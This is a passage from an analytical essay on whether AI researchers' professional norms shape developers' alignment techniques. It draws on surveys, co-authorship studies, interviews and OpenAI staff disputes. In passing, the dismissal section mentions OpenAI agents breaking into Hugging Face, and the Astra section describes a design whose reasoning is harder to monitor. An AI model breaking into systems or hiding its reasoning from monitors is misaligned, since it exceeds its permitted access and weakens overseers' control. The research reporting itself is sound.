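The best evidence that researchers drop academic norms when they move is that they publish less, which two teams found in separate data. Stern had found that biologists accepted lower pay for the freedom to do science. Many AI researchers have evidently made the opposite choice, giving up an important academic practice, usually for much more money. But publishing is a norm about sharing results, and researchers could abandon it while keeping their views on how to train a model or test a claim. Akcigit and colleagues' figures would look the same if every researcher who left a university had kept using the same methods in private.

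The engineers Saxenian studied spread know-how as they moved around Silicon Valley, and researchers move between AI developers often enough that they could spread norms the same way. There are individual cases, such as Geoffrey Irving's success in bringing RLHF to DeepMind. The large datasets show only that norms could spread this way. They contain no example of a developer changing its alignment techniques after a group of people arrived from elsewhere.

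Other evidence also suggests that movers choose like-minded employers. Axios reports that top researchers want the freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach, along with computing power and influence over what a company builds. A four-month fellowship lets researcher and employer find out whether they agree before either signs a permanent contract. Money weakens the match, however. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern that some recruits come for the pay and not the mission.

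For alignment techniques, this kind of sorting seems the most likely of the three, though the case for it rests on what people say they want. Professional norms would then have a real but limited effect. They would influence which company a researcher joins, so a developer's staff list would predict its techniques even if nobody had changed anyone else's mind. A developer that wanted to switch methods could do so by hiring different people.

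None of the three datasets can test this, because none records which alignment techniques a person uses. A test would need yearly records of each researcher's methods and of what each employer was doing before the researcher arrived. Published papers are a poor source for either. People publish less than half as much after moving to industry, so there is less evidence of their methods just when those methods might change. Companies' internal code repositories and experiment logs would be much better, but developers regard these as secrets. The Census Bureau already lets economists analyse confidential earnings under strict rules about what they may release, and a similar arrangement could work for training records.

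The test would also need moves that people did not choose. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper, which described its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to other work, including projects on its Gemini models. If they kept their earlier standards of evidence when they joined Gemini, those standards would have carried over without the researchers having chosen a new employer. If they soon worked like everyone else on the project, the employer's influence would be the better explanation.

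Delays between jobs could help separate the influence of norms from that of technical knowledge. Some people who leave DeepMind must wait up to a year before they can join a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Details of a training recipe can go out of date in that time, but a conviction about what counts as a fair test should last. If researchers changed how their new employers trained models when they moved immediately, but not when they had waited a year, fresh technical knowledge would be a more plausible cause than professional identity.

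## Surveys and co-authorship maps: one research community or several

The professional account requires a community with its own norms, not just individual researchers with firm convictions. Machine-learning researchers as a whole might be that community. Alignment researchers might also form a separate community within the occupation, as might researchers who study AI's effects on discrimination, privacy and other present-day problems.

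### A broad occupation with loose borders

The best evidence of norms across the whole occupation is now seven years old. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues sent their survey to 3,030 authors from two leading conferences, and 17% answered at least part of it. Of those who answered, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These researchers expected to put a norm above their employer's wishes, as the professional account predicts, though they risked nothing by saying so in a survey.

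The survey contains much less about how researchers think they should build models. Its questions about research practice were mostly about sharing. 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model. While 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, someone could want that without having any opinion about RLHF, which OpenAI did not apply to InstructGPT until two years later.

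The occupation's borders may also be loose because that is useful to its members. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) argue that having no agreed definition of AI helps AI researchers move between disciplines and sectors. To claim the title, however, a researcher still needs expertise that many fields can recognise by their own standards. If this is right, adaptability is part of the professional identity, and someone who has learned to meet the standards of many fields seems unlikely to insist on one training method.

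### Who knows the alignment literature

Alignment researchers share a vocabulary that many of their colleagues don't know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from alignment and four from machine learning. For each idea, the table shows the percentage who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

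| Idea | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
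| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | The field's basic methods | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method of classification | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Models of how neighbouring variables depend on each other | 41% | 44% |

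People in industry also rarely knew the theoretical alignment terms. Safety researchers knew them much better, but were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning ideas, especially harder ones such as Markov random fields. They seem to have had a partly different education rather than the usual one with some extra reading.

The three groups also differed in their attitudes to AI risk. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. But all three groups tended to disagree that safety work often wastes time, and industry staff disagreed most.

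The sample is too small to support much of this. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. The percentages for respondents' occupations fit 86 answers, which would include only eight safety researchers. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. A few people from the same programme would probably share a vocabulary even if safety researchers elsewhere did not.

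The list of ideas also leans towards theory and includes neither RLHF nor interpretability. Someone could work on DPO every day without hearing of coherent extrapolated volition, so Field's results are better evidence of who reads the theoretical literature than of who uses which technique.

Field suggests that many sceptics of AI risk may not know the literature. Yet respondents' views barely changed after they read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology. One short passage may be too little to change anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI may also be the ones who read about it.

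### What alignment researchers expect of each other

A larger survey covers only alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 people that spring through their company, AE Studio, and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited nearly all of the respondents through LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers post. The respondents included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller organisations. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

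The survey asked people for their own opinions and for their guesses about what the alignment community believed. One topic was whether alignment work conflicts with making AI more capable, the issue behind the dispute over RLHF. Respondents generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. They also disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive, but they expected the rest of the community to see them as incompatible.

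Social psychologists call this pattern pluralistic ignorance, and it makes the norm's existence hard to establish. A researcher who wrongly expects disapproval may turn down a project like RLHF, so a norm that few people privately accept could still affect which methods get built. The associates in British law firms behaved somewhat like this when they opposed a job they had privately wanted. A researcher might also do the project and avoid talking about it. The survey had no question about what people had done, so its results can't distinguish the two. Alignment researchers interviewed in 2024 about their community's norms would probably have given a misleading answer on this point.

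Respondents were much better at predicting which research directions their peers found promising. They ranked evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by practical methods such as fine-tuning and reducing deception. Approaches that rely on AI to solve alignment came next, and theoretical work came last. This survey comes closer than any of the others to showing a shared professional opinion about alignment techniques.

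Researchers could agree in this way without sharing a norm, because people who read the same forum can see which topics attract posts and jobs. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. Of these reasons, prestige among peers is the most relevant to the professional account. However, AE Studio pursues neglected approaches itself, so it has a reason to think the popular ones are overrated. The ranking may also have changed since Google DeepMind and Anthropic revised their interpretability programmes.

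### Safety and ethics

Researchers who study AI's present-day harms usually describe their field as AI ethics. They and AI safety researchers have often criticised each other's priorities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure how separate the two groups are. They selected and sorted papers in four steps:

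1. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025.
2. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords.
3. They had a language model judge from the title and abstract whether safety or ethics was the main topic, which left 6,442.
4. They divided each paper's number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords.

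Papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller then classified authors by combining the scores of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and concluded that safety and ethics researchers work largely apart. That figure is hard to interpret because 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed, and they do not explain how they counted collaborations among those authors. The mixed category may also exaggerate how many people work on both subjects, since a single keyword from the other list can be enough to put an author in it.

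Roytburg and Miller's best-known finding is that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. Their data are actually about authors rather than papers, and show that 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers run through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The concentration would therefore be nearly as high without a divide between the two fields, because almost all of it comes from a few prolific people who connect everyone in the network.

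The distances between researchers are more informative. Roytburg and Miller could connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers in five steps or fewer, where each step goes from one person to a co-author. The figure was 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9% for pairs with one of each. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer on average to safety researchers than to each other. The figure for mixed pairs was still below the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random, so there is a modest gap between the two groups.

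The keywords also affect what the study can show about alignment techniques. "Human feedback" is on the list of safety keywords, so a paper about preference training could count as safety research even if its authors only wanted a better chatbot and had no connection with the safety community.

The interests of AI ethics and AI safety researchers also overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers gathered from an earlier review and the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and safety papers with risks from future capabilities. Researchers in both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

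### What counts as evidence

Communities can study the same problem and still disagree about what would prove a solution works. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

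The contrast over harms comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to a single class and defined ethics as research on the harm AI causes to people and groups. The figure for automated metrics is more useful, because their definition of safety does not require such tests. It suggests that safety researchers have kept the usual machine-learning practice of comparing methods by their benchmark scores.

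Researchers' backgrounds seem to affect which evidence they value. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than other researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines less often. However, some technical researchers also had doubts about their own methods, and one participant complained that people "have this obsession with a single metric".

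These preferences could influence whether researchers use people or an AI model to compare answers in preference training. A researcher who thinks you have to ask people about harm would hesitate to replace them with a model. One who trusts benchmarks would want to know whether the AI judge gets equally good scores. Bo and colleagues point out that even in RLHF, people supply a training signal and are not themselves studied. They also think technical methods such as AI constitutions give up some validity to save time and money, so researchers could choose such methods for those savings rather than out of professional habit.

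### How a safety community sustains itself

The case for a distinct safety community rests more on institutions than on co-authorship. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made that case in a 2024 ethnography, which calls AI safety an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their account, web forums and career advice bring people in and help them find jobs, while forecasting, research papers and prize competitions give members common questions and ways to earn recognition. Much of the early money and many of the ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and from its interest in the distant future.

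In an interview for Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed said the community's members came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy. They read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and built on one another's forum posts without waiting for peer review. The community also had its own philanthropies, nonprofits, think tanks and polling organisations. A researcher at an AI developer could therefore win approval, and perhaps her next job, from people outside the company, as the idea of an occupational community requires.

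Ahmed is a critic who considers many of the community's fears speculative, but people inside the field have also described it as separate. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine-learning venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods.

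The community's norms are still mostly informal. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a written code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and make their claims easier to verify. The code is meant to reduce both the heavy reliance on trust and reputation that Ahmed and colleagues had observed and the risk that a close-knit group will all think alike.

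Funding has changed since Ahmed's team began its research in 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. These new funders may reward different work. The paper also found that interpretability receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Grants therefore cannot explain its popularity. Professional enthusiasm may explain more of it, but developers also fund much interpretability research themselves, and grant records don't include that spending.

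### A space between fields

Sociologists have also questioned whether AI safety is a single community. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a conference paper based on experiments, co-authorship and job advertisements, describes AI safety as a "space between fields" where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments collaborate and exchange resources. People with hybrid credentials connect the academic and commercial sides.

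For *What holds AI safety together*, which appears to come from the same project, two doctoral students mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers by 1,815 authors. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most had changed sector mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers but were less central to the network than leading universities, which suggests that their researchers collaborate mostly in-house.

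People who move between employers may therefore hold the community together. The companies' insularity suggests separate communities, because methods that a team develops among colleagues can become specific to that company. Both findings depend on which papers the students chose, which they did by hand based on what practitioners regard as important. One commenter pointed out that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows may also list their universities as affiliations, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis with a larger set of papers.

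Mixed credentials seem to weaken the professional account. A physicist, a philosopher and a software engineer who all work on alignment have no shared training to give them common norms, and no obvious standard for judging one another. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* argues that this kind of ambiguity is productive because it lets institutions cooperate without first agreeing on what safety is or who counts as an expert.

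The reply is persuasive about how the field gets work done, but it gives less support to the argument that shared training makes organisations alike, because people can exchange methods without sharing the norms behind them. For example, a university researcher might help a company with interpretability out of curiosity, while the company wants fewer faults in its product.

### Which identity could explain the choice of technique

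Nearly everyone who trains models identifies as a machine-learning researcher, at Mistral and Alibaba as much as at Anthropic, so this identity can't explain why developers choose different alignment techniques. It could explain what developers have in common, such as the habit of settling arguments about methods with benchmarks. That habit would often lead to the same choice as market logic, as in Meta's switch to DPO.

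"Safety researcher" is the most promising identity for explaining differences between developers. Safety researchers are a minority with their own institutions, they agree fairly well about which research directions are promising, and some developers employ more of them than others. Their influence should be easiest to see in how early a developer took up RLHF, or in how much it spends on interpretability and readable reasoning. The identity is less useful for explaining which of those methods a developer prefers, because safety researchers disagree about whether to study a model's behaviour or its internals.

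Identifying as an ethics researcher might explain why someone prefers to ask affected people what a model should do. Few of the people who chose RLHF, constitutional AI or DPO seem to have come from the ethics community, so this identity may better explain which methods developers neglect than which ones they choose.

This evidence covers what researchers believe, know or publish, but none of the surveys recorded which techniques respondents' employers used in released models. A researcher can rank interpretability first and still spend the year on preference training because her manager asked her to. DeepSeek adopted constitutional AI, though there was no sign that its staff belonged to the safety community. It would be more useful to ask the few people who choose a developer's training methods whose criticism they would mind most, and to compare their answers with the methods they chose.

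## Interviews and workplace disputes inside AI companies

Social scientists have interviewed many people who work on making AI products fair or safe, but hardly any of the few who choose a large model's training methods. The interviews still offer evidence about what staff do when their idea of good work conflicts with what managers want, a question that surveys leave open. Staff may get the method changed, give way or leave. A few public disputes at OpenAI add evidence from people much closer to the training of large models.

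### Responsible-AI staff

Companies use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 on the people who do this work.

| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
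| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Observing and questioning people as they work | 3 | – |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | – |

Most of the evidence is therefore what people told interviewers. This is good evidence of which obstacles they notice, but there are only two experiments, so there is little evidence of which obstacles matter most.

Deng and colleagues found that the work has become more professional. In the earlier studies, checks for bias often depended on one enthusiastic employee, and some began with "water cooler conversations". Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs and routine procedures, and some employees' performance targets now include documentation. But employers set the job titles and performance targets, so this kind of professionalisation could strengthen corporate logic as much as professional logic.

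Many staff also seem to have learned to care about the subject from their employer or the law. In Britain and the United States, people often said they first took it seriously when their company introduced a policy. In continental Europe, they often credited the EU's data protection law. If they had learned this from their profession, more of them would probably have mentioned their training or colleagues elsewhere.

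More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing products. About as many reported that staff lacked training, but Deng and colleagues consider the lack of company support perhaps the more important obstacle. Responsible AI work was short of people, time and money, and some staff said their colleagues avoided it because other projects offered more resources. A company can therefore end up with fewer people who care about a method even if it never forbids that method.

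Staff who wanted more support used four main arguments with their managers: they offered to make the work easier, or pointed to long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, or regulation. None of these arguments was about what a good machine-learning researcher would do. Like the drug court staff, they argued in terms their managers would accept.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how companies frustrate their ethics staff. The researchers contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four of them worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many of those who declined to be interviewed had signed non-disclosure agreements or had taken advice from company lawyers.

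Ethics staff described their colleagues as mostly friendly to the idea of ethics work. The staff had trouble when a recommendation threatened to delay a launch, because product managers controlled the time and the budget. A former employee of a large company recalled being told, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive.

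Metrics caused a second difficulty. One intern's team had to show that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing down users' engagement, and he never saw strong enough evidence of this. Engineers given a tool for measuring fairness wanted to know what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. More recently, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI broke up that team in 2026, the same year it closed its video app, Sora. A reorganised team may continue its work, but its members may have to win over new managers.

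Ali and colleagues also interviewed people who had stopped making ethical arguments. One researcher very rarely used the word "fairness" with product teams, and told them she was there to help make a better product. Another interviewee left his company because he expected to find a serious problem shortly before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection.

These accounts contain little open resistance. Staff negotiated, gave way or left, much as the corporate explanation predicts. Other employees may also have had less contact with ethics staff than the interviews suggest. Ali and colleagues separately contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

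### Red teams and their managers

Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this or closely related work in technology companies, universities and government projects. Most were in their twenties, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven interviewees said that testing came late, after others had built the software, so any serious problem it found was expensive to fix. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the "blue team", which defends the system, win. Another tester's team found a way to shut down the sensors behind a weather-forecasting system. Managers first thought the team's fake disaster warnings might make good publicity, then grew furious and ordered the attacks to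 stop. The testers switched off the features their attacks needed.

Managers in the weather case therefore changed how a model was checked, against the testers' judgement. Ren and colleagues also report a change started by a tester. He needed large amounts of convincing misinformation and began using ChatGPT to rewrite a few good examples, and his whole team adopted the method. He seems to have proposed it because it saved work, so market logic explains the change at least as well as a professional norm does.

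University and company interviewees also preferred different techniques. One university researcher favoured constitutional AI because he could change a model's principles quickly when laws or users' values changed. A tester at a social media company worked from a list of keywords, and his team's discussions did not go beyond the list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company was content to be the second least compliant in the industry on safety, but not the least. People with similar technical skills apparently did quite different work depending on their employer, though with so few interviews the difference could also reflect who chose to work where.

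Testers may have lost so many arguments because they had low standing in the occupation. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another the whole red team were part-time interns. These cases give some support to the prediction that respected members of the occupation have more say over methods, but the testers also had low rank, which could explain the same result.

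### How far the findings apply to alignment researchers

Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether findings about ordinary industry apply to the development of large models, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers should study. Some of the findings probably do apply, since an interpretability team also wants time and computing power that a product team could use and has trouble expressing its results as a number.

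The comparison with ethics staff is weaker for preference training. Ethics staff usually advise a product team from outside and can only ask for changes, whereas the people who train a reward model are making the product. The company cannot release a model without them, and several rich competitors would like to hire them, so they should be better able to insist on a method than the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. But they may have less reason to insist, because managers already want what they produce.

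### Jan Leike leaves OpenAI

Jan Leike was one researcher with that kind of bargaining power. He co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback and led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

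Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups.

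John Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment research and left for Anthropic three months later. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. His account suggests that not every departure that year was a protest. By spring 2025, when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, few of the company's original safety overseers remained. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that only two of the five senior staff who sat on OpenAI's new safety committee in 2024 were still in similar roles.

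Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning. He announced that his new team would work on scalable oversight, automated alignment research and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. His team at OpenAI had worked on all three, so he clearly carried his research agenda over to his new job. He also seems to have chosen a like-minded employer, since Anthropic was already studying scalable oversight.

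OpenAI continued its alignment research. In June 2024 it published a paper on CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Leike was a co-author of the paper. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December. Both companies kept using preference training. The dispute changed where several researchers worked and perhaps how much computing power they had, but there is no sign that it changed how either company trained its released models.

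### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. All three had helped start the 2025 position paper on readable reasoning. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni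 believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three dismissed researchers called the company's reasons pretexts, which OpenAI has repeatedly denied.

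Outsiders cannot settle this without the investigation's findings. The two accounts could both be partly true, because a researcher can break a company's rule while doing what colleagues in the field consider normal. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They said Korbak had followed the policies as they stood and the norms that had long governed OpenAI's work with outsiders. They added that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and believed senior staff supported his work.

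OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses Aschenbrenner's account. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that the company treated this as a leak.

In both disputes, researchers regarded certain people outside the company as colleagues, while the company regarded them as outsiders. This is one of the clearest conflicts between professional and corporate logic in the history of AI developers, because an occupational community depends on members showing their work to peers elsewhere, and a company needs to control what it discloses. As with developers' restrictions on publishing, the norm at stake concerns openness, not training methods. Wang's case fits this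 pattern less well, because the reason she reported had nothing to do with outside researchers.

The three also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end or limit METR's access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI therefore kept its commitment to outside checking after dismissing the people who had argued for it. However, it can redact confidential information from what the assessors publish.

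### Astra and readable reasoning

A disagreement about the design of OpenAI's Astra model was closer to a dispute over technique. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a more efficient design also called a looped Transformer. The model passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so some of its reasoning never appears in the text.

The Information broke the story on 1 September, alarming safety researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues responded that the reporting had caused undue worry and that the company had placed limits on the looped design. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 position paper. They agreed that reasoning should be readable but disagreed about whether Astra's design broke that norm.

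The limits may be the best evidence so far that a professional norm has changed how a developer builds a model, since market incentives alone would favour using the more efficient design in full. But outsiders cannot check how strict the limits are or whether OpenAI chose them for its own security after the break-in at Hugging Face. Pachocki's influence could also come as much from his rank as from his standing among researchers.

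The dismissed researchers were working on the same problem. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits. They denied leaking the story and said it had damaged their efforts. In their letter, they argued that as long as developers rely on monitoring for safety, they should not do anything that makes models harder to monitor. The 2025 paper had allowed developers to trade some readability for other benefits, so at least these three of its authors had moved towards a much firmer norm in 15 months.

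### Letters signed across companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of competing AI companies published a joint letter on the "right to warn" the public about risks. Most came from OpenAI, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also signed. The signatories wanted companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation and to stop using agreements that forbid criticism.

A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. At an earlier count, they included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni report 394 signatories from OpenAI, about a third of the total.

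The letter is good evidence that many people at rival companies share a concern and are willing to say so together, but weaker evidence of a profession standing up to employers. Pachocki signed it, as did Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Signing is much less risky when a company's chief scientist has done so. The letter also suits companies that would like to slow down but worry about competitors, because its signers ask governments to help everyone slow down at once. The signers of both letters stopped short of asking any developer to adopt or drop an alignment technique.

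### Resistance and what outsiders hear about it

The professional account predicts that researchers will resist methods that break their community's norms. Alignment researchers at OpenAI have objected publicly and given up good jobs, which is more than the corporate explanation would predict. But they objected mainly to how the company behaved, how open it was and how it divided its resources. Researchers in these cases did not refuse to use RLHF, constitutional AI or DPO, or force a developer to replace any of them. The limits on Astra's design are the only plausible example of objections affecting how a developer built a released model, and those limits concern the readability of the model's reasoning.

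Disputes over training methods may still be more common than these cases suggest. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it. Others presumably signed and kept quiet. All the main disputes described here also took place at one company, which attracts unusual press attention.

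People who lose an argument and leave have more reason to write about it than people who win. If a researcher persuades her manager to keep a training method, she has no grievance to publish, and her company would probably treat the details as secret. Outsiders would see only that the next model was trained with the same method as the last one.
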